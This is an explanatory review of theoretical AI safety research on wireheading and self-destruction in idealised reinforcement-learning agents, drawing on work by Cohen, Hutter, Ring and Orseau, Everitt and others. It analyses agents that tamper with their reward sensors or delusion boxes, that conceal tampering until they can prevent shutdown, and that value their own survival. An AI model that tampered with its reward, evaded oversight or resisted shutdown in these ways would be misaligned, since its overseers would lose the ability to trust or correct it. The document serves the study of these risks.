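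Leike and Hutter regarded these priors as unnatural but reported that nobody had found a satisfactory test for whether a prior is natural. The result matters here because it shows that AIXI can explore little and survive, yet still wirehead, depending on its prior. A prior that is dogmatic about tidying would keep the robot away from both the stairs and the camera. If the prior were instead dogmatic about covering the camera, the robot would cover it at the first opportunity, however little it had explored, as long as it expected some reward from doing so.

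### Destroyed or incapacitated

Researchers have dealt with AIXI's failure by adding exploration. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment:

- The Thompson sampling agent picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. It then picks again. It is weakly optimal.
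- BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. It is also weakly optimal.
- Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and considers exploratory expeditions of every length. It is strongly optimal under the condition about far-sightedness.

Random ε-greedy exploration isn't enough for this purpose. An agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t would, on average, explore at only one of steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and could easily miss something that can be discovered only at those steps.

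The 2020 paper proves that exploring enough to meet the guarantee leads such agents to ruin. Its main assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever. The assumption allows single rewards of 1, even infinitely many, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about.

The proof begins with a lemma that a strongly optimal agent must try everything. More exactly, if a situation keeps recurring and a program could recognise it, then with probability 1 the agent will carry out every computable, fixed-length course of action from that situation infinitely often.

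Suppose the robot has rolled forward at the top of the stairs five times and will never do so again. Now consider another house, identical so far, in which the sixth attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. The robot would have the same experiences in both houses, because it never makes the sixth attempt. In the second house it could always get a value of 1 by trying again, but it never would, and No Heaven keeps its actual value below 1. A strongly optimal agent can't keep doing this in any computable environment, so it can't stop after five attempts, or after any other number.

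The lemma applies to destruction. Suppose that each time the robot rolls forward there, it has at least a 10 per cent chance of breaking beyond repair. As with the robot near the ledge, its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero. An agent that keeps getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, will therefore be destroyed with probability 1.

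An agent can escape destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues then call it incapacitated. They explain that the word wouldn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself, but that an autopilot or a person who could no longer do so by any means would have lost a great deal of ability. The description would fit a robot that had lost its wheels, but also one whose owner had made its whole world perfectly safe. The second case seems less alarming than the word suggests, although it would be very hard to arrange for an agent with wide powers.

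The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker. Either destruction happens, or recognisable opportunities for it become too rare to occur in a lasting share of the agent's time.

These results support premise 2, with two qualifications. Turner wrote that an agent that tried everything would quickly kill itself, whereas the theorem only shows that it eventually will. Inq's probability of exploring falls towards zero, so it might survive for a very long time. The theorem also concerns an agent that takes every computable environment seriously, including a house where the sixth fall down the stairs leads to endless reward. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with reasonable beliefs about gravity can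 leave this untested too, but then it gives up the guarantee.

If the tidying robot can cover its camera and receive a reward of 1 at every step for ever, its world contains a heaven. This violates the No Heaven assumption, so the general theorem doesn't apply once the robot has found it. A strongly optimal agent could then stay there and stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that the three existing agents try everything even so. Inq would therefore eventually cover its camera, if it still could, and doing so wouldn't stop it from testing the stairs. We can't tell from the theorem which it would do first.

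General agents thus face a choice between exploring enough for the guarantee, which leads to ruin, and surviving without it. Recent papers still disagree about this choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's failure to become optimal as a problem that exploration such as Thompson sampling can relieve, while *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as part of its solution. Cohen and colleagues considered stopping reasonable, given the harm exploration can do. Premise 3 is therefore sound advice for a designer who wants an agent to last, but it doesn't determine which actions the agent will leave untried.

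### Simulators that restart

The main objection to premises 2 and 3 is that an agent can do its dangerous exploring in a simulator. When a simulated robot falls down the stairs, the program puts it back at the start, so the fall wastes only a few seconds of computing. Since every state leads back to the start, the simulator has no traps. The theorem about ruin doesn't apply there because it assumes that the environment never restarts. Cohen and colleagues list simulation as an established approach to safe exploration and give driving as an example.

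In the earlier example with a button and a ledge, a manufacturer lost robots before the shared policy switched to the button. In a simulator, those robots would restart. If Turner's argument relies on death to interrupt learning before the agent discovers wireheading, it fails for any agent that can practise both fatal actions and wireheading in simulation.

The first of two replies to the objection is that restarts end when the agent leaves the simulator. The real house may have a polished step or a loose carpet that the programmers left out, and a fall there can't be undone. A robot that went on trying everything after delivery would face the danger the theorem describes, so it would need to restrict its exploration from then on, as premise 3 requires. But that restriction can't undo what the robot has already learned. If it learned to cover its camera in the simulator, it may keep doing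 so in the house.

The other reply is that the simulator may not contain the real reward apparatus. Programmers might model the toys and stairs in detail but calculate the reward directly from the positions of the simulated toys. Over a million restarts, the simulated robot could learn to avoid death, but it could not learn what happens when it covers its camera, because it has no working camera to cover. Its first chance to try this form of wireheading would come in the real house, where it may no longer be exploring.

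During training, the real apparatus is the program that calculates the reward and the computer it runs on. An agent whose actions could affect either one could tamper with its actual reward from inside the simulation. Restarting the simulation with the robot back at the top of the stairs wouldn't necessarily undo the tampering, and it wouldn't repair a training run that the agent had crashed.

The objection therefore refutes premise 2 as a claim about all training, but not as a claim about agents acting outside a simulator. Whether the objection also makes wireheading likely depends on what the simulator contains and what the agent's actions can affect.

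### Exploration under supervision

An agent can also learn about a dangerous world from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep mistakes survivable while the child learns which risks to avoid. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. On some steps it hands control to a mentor, who could be a person, and learns from what happens. On the others it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs.

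The probability that Mentee hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the authors proved that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They also proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would do from the same position. The proofs assume that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted, and that its starting beliefs allow for the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may outperform it.

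This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, because a mentor who never finds the best policy sets a lower standard. It doesn't ensure survival either. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and wrong beliefs can still lead Mentee into a trap when it chooses its own actions. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's present position, so a Mentee in an inescapable trap would match a mentor who took over there.

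In one experiment, a simplified Mentee moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave −30 at every step for ever, and the same chance of holding a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start. One step in a trap therefore cancelled out the expected reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

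Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The other learners explored until they fell into traps, although each initially treated any given cell as equally likely to hold a trap or be empty. The result illustrates the theorem well, but the mentor knew exactly where the traps were, which made the task much easier than supervising an agent in a real house would be.

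Stricter supervision is possible in simpler worlds. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Kosoy on an agent that takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen its mentor do so. If there are finitely many states and the agent can fully observe them, its total loss compared with the best policy stays finite, as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. A robot built this way wouldn't cover its camera unless it had seen its mentor do so in the same state. The method doesn't extend to worlds where a state may never recur.

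Alternatively, a supervisor can let the agent choose its actions and block the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the supervisor can recognise danger reliably, since it interferes least with a successful agent. But they worry that some dangerous sequences of actions may be too complicated for a supervisor to recognise, even though the supervisor would never carry them out.

Other methods build caution into the agent itself, but they treat death and wireheading differently. One method allows only actions after which the agent can probably return to its present state. It would keep the robot off the stairs, but it would let the robot drape a cloth over its camera if it could take the cloth off again. Another method has the agent maximise its reward in the worst case that it considers plausible. This agent would also have reason to avoid the stairs, but a covered camera that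 reliably reports a clear floor would look like an unusually safe source of reward. Both agents restrict their exploration as premise 3 requires, but neither restriction gives them a reason to leave the camera uncovered.

Mentee's supervision has a different gap, because it applies only to exploration. A mentor who never touches the camera gives Mentee no experience of covering it. But if Mentee has learned enough about cloths and lenses to predict the result, it may already rate covering the camera as the best action, and can then do so on one of its own steps.

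## Agents that cannot foresee their destruction, or prefer it

Restricting exploration removes only one cause of self-destruction. An agent that always takes the action it rates best will still destroy itself if it doesn't know that the action is fatal, or if it prefers death to staying alive. Turner's argument relies on something keeping real agents away from lethal actions, so it matters whether that safeguard also works when they aren't exploring.

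### The anvil problem

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards. The computation that chooses the actions doesn't appear inside any of these programs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents dualistic, because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A person playing a video game is in a similar position, since they still hold the controller after their character dies.

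Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that this would be disastrous for an AIXI running on a physical computer. *Anvil Problem* quotes him as saying that AIXI would sooner or later smash itself with an anvil "just to see what happens", and so would its computable version AIXItl, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. AIXItl considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps per decision, so it takes too long to be one of the programs it considers.

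Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) develops the case as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI, and its main argument is about simplicity. Suppose a robot has received observations at every step of its life. The simplest programs that reproduce this past go on printing observations, while a program that prints the same past and then stops needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the robot gives the program that stops about a millionth of the weight of one that continues. Nothing the robot sees before the anvil lands can change that ratio. Bensinger compares the robot to someone who has had a series of bizarre accidents while making toast but still has no reason to think the next attempt will end the universe.

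What AIXI would expect instead depends on its past. Bensinger suggests that if it had noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might expect to see more clearly once the camera was smashed.

But ignorance alone doesn't give AIXI a reason to pick up the anvil. It tries something only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, and it expects no benefit if it thinks the room will look the same afterwards. Yudkowsky's claim that it would eventually pick up the anvil is therefore too strong. The more realistic danger is that AIXI accepts a fatal risk for a trivial benefit. Suppose tidying gives the robot a reward of 0.5 per step, for a return of 5 at γ = 0.9, and rolling down the stairs would raise this to 5.1 if the robot survived. If the true chance of a fatal fall is 50 per cent, rolling down is worth 2.55. A robot that puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 values it at about 5.09,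 so it would roll down even if it never explored.

### Learning about death without dying

One reply to Yudkowsky is that every agent that learns by trial and error has this problem. If some mistakes are irreversible and the agent doesn't yet know which, it can make a fatal one whether or not it can represent its own computer. A parent commenting on Bensinger's post wrote that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed their children long ago if nobody had watched over them. Bensinger replied that the important question was whether AIXI ever grows up. He conceded that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

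Bensinger's fictional defender of AIXI proposes that it might learn to avoid danger if its reward were lowered a little whenever it lifted an anvil or approached a volcano. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so after eight hazards that lowered its reward, it should expect a ninth to do the same.

Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, and would expect no punishment for a hazard they had overlooked. Small punishments that soon end don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. To outweigh that possibility, AIXI would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. That total is 10 for a robot that can earn up to 1 per step at γ = 0.9. If AIXI noticed that punishments came only when someone's hand was near the button, it might test the cliff when nobody was there.

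These objections are strongest when people administer the punishments. If a heat sensor lowers the reward automatically, "hotter is worse" is a simpler rule than "hotter is worse, except in the fire", so AIXI has good reason to stay out of the fire. Learning to avoid ledges is harder, because the floor next to a drop feels like any other floor. Bensinger gives the example of a robot that rescues mountain climbers. Its trainers can't simply punish it for going near cliffs, and a single wrong movement there could destroy it.

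People also learn about death by watching it happen to others. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't do this because it doesn't think of itself as one agent among many. When someone smashes its twin, its own observations continue, and it treats the wreck as just another image. A commenter suggested giving mirrors to several copies of AIXItl and letting them read each other's observations and rewards. The simplest explanation of all this data might be that the same kind of machine produces every stream, including each copy's own. If an anvil then turned one stream into garbage, the surviving copies would have a reason to avoid anvils. The commenter called this plausible but offered no proof. The copies would need only a rule that connects smashed machines with garbage, not a complete model of themselves.

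The defender finally proposes that engineers teach the robot which machine it runs on, for example by holding a magnet near one component and letting the robot see its right arm slow down. Bensinger answers that AIXI would still assume that its future choices follow from its memories, no matter how well it predicted the readings of a sensor aimed at its own circuits.

This is true of AIXI's definition, but the robot may be able to survive without the missing insight. AIXI can consider the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on a certain box leaves the arm limp, the camera dark and the reward at 0 forever. After enough harmless tampering, this might even be the simplest explanation of what it has seen. It would then protect the box without concluding that the box was doing its thinking, much as people who believe in an immaterial soul still tend to protect their bodies.

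### Putting the agent inside its world

Some researchers have tried to repair the theory. The usual version of AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI may therefore not be among the environments the first one considers. AIXI has the same difficulty describing the machine it runs on.

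In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI assumes that a single process generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so the agent can consider the possibility that its actions obey the same laws as everything else. According to the paper, researchers had usually assumed that this approach fails but had not proved it.

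In the simplest test, the environment repeats the agent's last action back as a reward, so action 1 brings reward 1 and action 0 brings reward 0. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this pattern reliably. The probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. But if they rescale its probabilities to always add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the history never ends.

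The failure occurs only when an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that confuses it, so the theorem does not establish whether it would behave well in an ordinary environment such as a house.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI. It gives the agent and its environments access to the same imaginary oracle, which can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then once again include a world that contains the agent. A program with access to random numbers can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs, although the theory still assumes unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, a related design, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 and described the agent as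 just some of the bits in the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

None of these designs comes with a proof that the agent will avoid the anvil. Even if an agent can represent its own destruction, it still has to learn what would cause it.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

The mathematics of standard AIXI already includes a form of death. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and it can't remove them in advance, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will run forever. The probabilities the agent gives to its possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1, forming what mathematicians call a semimeasure.

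Suppose the robot rolls towards the stairs, and an environment ν gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing carpet next and 0.3 to seeing a polished step. The missing probability is 0.1. In general, after a history h and an action a, it is

L(h,a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e|h,a)

where e runs over every possible combination of observation and reward. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. If nothing arrives, the agent can't act again, because its policy needs a latest observation to respond to.

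They proved that an agent that maximises value treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. Value is a sum over possible observations, so an observation that never arrives adds nothing. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of dying before the next step, and can expect a return of 5 if it survives, its value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death to make this calculation.

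This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because AIXI can count a falling anvil as the loss of all future reward. It doesn't address Bensinger's point that AIXI would give that outcome very little probability. The rescaling that helped joint AIXI also has a drawback here. It would raise the probability of the carpet to 0.67 and that of the step to 0.33, leaving no missing probability to represent death. The rescaled agent would have to learn about death as an ordinary state in which the camera is dark and the reward is always 0.

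### Confidence that grows with survival

An agent that survives a risk becomes more confident that there was no risk. Suppose the robot initially thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two houses. In one, each trip down the stairs has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, and in the other the stairs are safe. Each trip it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the dangerous house by 0.9. After 20 trips, it thinks there is about an 11 per cent chance that it is in the dangerous house and estimates the risk of the next trip at 1.1 per cent. After 50 trips, it estimates the risk at about 0.05 per cent, although the risk is still 10 per cent if it is in the dangerous house.

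Martin and colleagues proved in general that an agent never comes to believe more strongly in a risky environment relative to an otherwise identical safe one. Its relative belief in the risky environment falls every time it survives a real risk, and can't rise because the only evidence for that environment would be the agent's own death, which it can't learn from.

The robot's reasoning is sound. If a manufacturer put half its robots in safe houses and half in dangerous ones, about 995 of every 1,000 robots still running after 50 trips would be in safe houses. The estimate is therefore right for the survivors as a group, though it is badly wrong for the few in dangerous houses.

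AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal, because it learns only about the actions it takes. If a robot running AIXI never steps off a deadly ledge, its experience is equally consistent with the ledge being deadly or harmless, so it can go on believing that the ledge is deadly. The robot can learn only so much caution from small injuries, because a painful slip makes the stairs seem more dangerous, but taking the same risk without slipping makes them seem safer. The robot is safest if it becomes cautious early enough to avoid collecting such reassuring evidence.

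### Rewards that make death the better option

An agent can also fully understand a danger and choose it. In a world without death, adding the same number b to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy's return changes by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the agent can die and death is always worth 0, adding b changes the value of staying alive but not the value of being dead, so a sufficiently negative b can make dying the best choice.

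Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step for as long as it runs. At γ = 0.9, living is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and death is worth 0, so the robot preserves itself. If the owner subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the robot prefers to die. Martin and colleagues studied an ideal agent for which death is the worst outcome if rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best if they are between −1 and 0.

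Their theorem about self-preservation covers only certain, immediate death. The robot could still accept a job that gave a reward of 1 per step with a 5 per cent chance of death each time. The job's expected return is about 6.6, compared with 5 for tidying, although it would destroy the robot after about 20 steps on average. A spell of negative rewards does not always make an agent prefer death, either. A robot that expected rewards of −0.5 per step for five steps and 1 per step afterwards would have a return of about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, so it would carry on. At γ = 0.5, it would prefer death, because the later rewards are discounted so heavily that the return is about −0.9.

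The effect is relevant to Turner's fourth premise, that whatever keeps agents from taking lethal actions will also keep them from wireheading. The original tidying robot gets 0.6 per step for tidying and 1 for covering its camera. The table shows its returns at γ = 0.9 after the owner subtracts a fixed amount from every reward.

| Subtracted from each reward | Cover the camera | Tidy | Fall and break | Best choice |
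|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Cover the camera |
| 0.8 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Cover the camera |
| 1.2 | −2 | −6 | 0 | Fall and break |

The shift changes how attractive death is, but covering the camera beats tidying in every row. The setting that keeps the agent alive therefore doesn't stop it from covering the camera if it knows its options. The premise could still hold for agents that don't know what covering the camera would do.

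Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. Another weakness, shown in the middle row of the table, is that an agent able to raise its rewards above 0 by tampering with them would prefer that to dying.

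### Costs per step in ordinary training

The same preference can arise in ordinary training, without AIXI or semimeasures. Engineers often charge an agent a small cost c for every step, so that it finishes its task quickly. Suppose a goal worth +1 is five steps away, a pit worth −1 is one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. Without discounting, the returns are

goal: 1 − 5c
pit: −1 − c

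The pit is better than the goal when −1 − c > 1 − 5c, or when the cost c is greater than 0.5. At a cost of 0.3, the goal gives −0.5 and the pit gives −1.3. At 0.6, the goal gives −2 and the pit gives −1.6, so the best policy is to jump into the pit.

A learner may choose the pit at a far smaller step penalty than this, because it first has to find the goal. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps and the learner's early wandering almost never reaches the goal. Wandering then returns −100c, which is worse than jumping into the pit once c exceeds 1/99, or about 0.01. At a penalty of 0.05, wandering returns −5 and the pit −1.05, while walking to the goal would return 0.75. Training pushes the learner towards the pit, and the more often it jumps in early, the less chance it has of discovering the goal.

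Simulators that restart after each fall make this worse, because a simulated robot can fall into the pit thousands of times, and training can reinforce the fall like any other successful behaviour. If engineers put the trained policy in a robot in a real house, the robot may head for the stairs and throw itself down them.

Programs that play games have also found ways to stop playing when they were about to lose. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy released a program that searches for button presses that raise certain numbers in a game's memory. It played Tetris badly and, just before it would have lost, paused the game and left it paused. The program used search rather than reinforcement learning, but it too gained by stopping the game.

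Rewarding every step instead creates the opposite problem. At +0.1 per step, the robot earns 1.5 by walking to the goal and 10 by wandering for all 100 steps, so it stays alive and never finishes its task. A better remedy is to keep the step penalty and set the value of death explicitly, by applying the penalty for the rest of the 100 steps after the robot falls. The pit then gives −1 − 100c, which is worse than both the goal and aimless wandering for any positive penalty c.

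## Planners that would seize their reward without having tried it

Limits on exploration can keep an agent from discovering by accident that tampering increases its reward, but an agent with a good model of the world may be able to infer this. The tidying robot could learn from ordinary work that its reward rises when its camera shows fewer toys and that it can't see through cloth. It could then infer that putting a cloth over the lens would bring a reward of 1 per step. It could predict in the same way that a fall down the stairs would break it. These predictions would lead the robot to avoid the stairs but cover the camera, contrary to Turner's fourth premise that whatever prevents the fall will also prevent the tampering.

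Everitt and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a future learning system couldn't find such exploits, since people can already see how they would work. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Random exploration would almost never produce the sequence, but an agent that understood the bug could use it to set its own score.

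They define an agent's incentives in terms of cause and effect. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent has tried or noticed, so a robot too simple to think of the cloth has the goal in this sense but does nothing about it. The practical question is what it takes for an agent to notice such an opportunity.

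### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent control its own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program that the box uses to convert input from the world into what the agent observes. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The tidying robot could use such a box to replace every camera picture with a picture of a clear floor.

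They considered four ideal agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of what it observes. It has the box report a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box to fake those observations if this is quicker than reaching the goal.
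- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world behind the box.

Ring and Orseau offered these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs. For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument compares two bounds. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could get the maximum reward honestly in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

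p > 1/(2 − r)

For the tidying robot, which can earn 0.6 per step by actually tidying, this threshold is about 71 per cent. The goal-seeking agent's threshold is much lower. If clearing the floor takes ten steps and faking a single picture takes one, it fakes the picture whenever it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 512.

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the delusion box as firmly as their argument requires. Turner disputes that real agents would explore this way, so the delusion box doesn't refute him by itself. The argument shows that a reward-maximising planner will tamper once it believes it can, but doesn't explain how it comes to believe this. *AIXIjs*, which includes a demonstration of wireheading, calls wireheading almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

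### Wireheading as a reason to stay alive

Ring and Orseau then made their agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite their code. In the simplest case, the agent either keeps its original code or turns into a "simpleton", which takes the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. The best possible reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward of 1 as long as it keeps its original code and less if that code is overwritten, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

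This result assumes that the box can change the reward without changing the agent's other observations, so the agent can still see threats coming. Covering the camera with a cloth is a poor way to tamper because it hides the stairs as well as the toys. A more capable robot would change the reward and still be able to see. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it can only fake its goal by replacing what it sees. Ring and Orseau expect that it might first look for somewhere safe, or pursue its goal without faking it.

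Successful tampering also gives an agent more to lose by dying. At γ = 0.9, a robot that tidies honestly would lose a return of 6 if it broke, while one that had secured the maximum reward would lose 10. Ring and Orseau also argue that an agent that cares only about survival will stop exploring in some environments, because the threat of losing its code acts like a negative reward. A planner could therefore explore very little to avoid dying, as Turner expects real agents to do, and still wirehead if it already believed it could.

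### Two explanations of the same reward

Michael Cohen, who helped prove that agents that explore enough to become optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated, has also argued that an advanced agent would look for ways to control its reward. He published the argument with Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) and discussed its assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

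The argument starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. By assumption, the box is always right, so the designers have made no mistake about what to reward. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful designers could avoid the whole problem.

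The agent can explain its past rewards with the distal hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box, or the proximal hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit the agent's experience perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. To find out which is right, the agent can write a number on paper and hold it in front of the lens. Cohen and Hutter, in an article for The Decoder, explain that the agent would then remember a reward that matched the paper and not the box. It would drop the distal hypothesis and work from then on to control what its camera sees.

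The full argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
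6. It would win a contest against less capable opponents who tried to stop it.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays one video game 50 times and then moves on to the next. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what earns points, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

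The last two assumptions affect when the agent would act. If it changed a number in its own memory, its owners would probably notice and shut it down, and it would lose a million years of reward. Cohen therefore expects the agent to secure itself against interference before it does anything conspicuous, or at the same time. He also thinks it would keep using energy to protect its camera, even from comets, as long as this made its reward slightly more certain. If he is right, people can't infer much from the good behaviour of an agent that isn't yet strong enough to get away with tampering.

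### The cost of a test

Exploration matters most to the assumptions about bias and cost. Suppose the robot gives probability p to the proximal hypothesis and can test it by covering its camera for one step. If the hypothesis is true, the robot leaves the cloth on and gets a reward of 1 per step. If it is false, the robot gets nothing for that step, takes the cloth off, and goes back to tidying for 0.6 per step. The test is worthwhile when

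p > 0.6(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.6γ)

| γ | Lowest probability at which the test is worthwhile |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.15% |

The more the robot cares about the distant future, the less likely the proximal hypothesis has to be for an experiment to be worthwhile, because one lost step matters little compared with a lifetime of higher rewards. Cohen agrees that his fourth assumption fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, because an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about.

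The more far-sighted an agent is, the less its bias matters. If the robot weighs hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does, and the proximal hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, that hypothesis starts with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A robot with a discount factor γ of 0.999 wouldn't run the test, but one with a γ of 0.9999 would, because its threshold is 0.015 per cent.

The result can change if a failed test is fatal. Suppose the owner scraps any robot that covers its camera and finds that this doesn't raise its reward. A robot whose test fails then loses all its future reward, so covering the camera is worthwhile only if p is above 60 per cent, whatever the value of γ. The risk of destruction does deter wireheading in this case, as Turner's fourth premise requires, but only because the owner has made the experiment fatal. When the cloth is easy to remove but damage from a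 fall is permanent, a planner that weighs consequences has reason to test the cloth but still avoid the stairs.

The strength of the bias depends on the task. Cohen thinks his third assumption fails for a program that can only move chess pieces. The hypothesis that it gets reward for winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, and no pawn move would test the difference. Everitt and Hutter (2016), however, argue in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a sufficiently intelligent chess player would change its sensors so that they always reported a win. The two positions are compatible because Everitt and Hutter's player can move limbs that affect its sensors as well as the board, while Cohen's can't reach anything outside the game.

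One of the interviewers asked whether designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that these rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that someone would have to send the agent this message, perhaps with a button. The agent could then believe that its reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, a belief only slightly more complicated than the original one. He thought it might be possible to add enough complications to make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and wanted researchers to look into it.

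The agent may learn from an accident instead of an experiment. If a curtain blows across the robot's lens while ten toys lie on the floor, the robot gets a reward of 1 that only the proximal hypothesis explains. The magic-box example assumes that no such accident has happened, but that is hard to guarantee in a house with children. Limiting the robot's exploration wouldn't stop it from learning this way.

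### Practising in imagination

The interviewers also compared reinforcement learning to evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people don't aim at this, so perhaps an agent selected for high reward wouldn't aim at reward either. Cohen answered that natural selection acts only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks haven't existed for long, so evolution has had little time to produce people who take full advantage of them. By contrast, a training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imagined situations and improve the policy on those too.

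This makes death less of a safeguard against wireheading than Turner expects. In the earlier Q-learning example, three in four robots fell off a ledge before they had pressed their reward button twice, the number of presses they needed to learn to prefer it. If a robot has a model that correctly predicts the button's reward, the algorithm can run both updates on imagined presses, so the robot learns to prefer the button without going near it. Imagined falls can also teach it to avoid the ledge without breaking any robots.

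The result depends on the reward the model predicts. A model that has learned only from tidying may predict no reward for pressing the button, in which case imagined practice will reinforce the robot's existing habits. A model that has learned how camera pictures determine reward is more likely to correctly predict the reward for covering the lens. Imagined practice therefore lets an agent skip the dangerous trials, but only if it has learned enough about its reward from safe ones.

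### Planners that keep their present reward function

A planner that foresees all this may still have no incentive to tamper, depending on how it scores its plans. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a design principle called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores that future with its current reward function, even if the plan would change the function.

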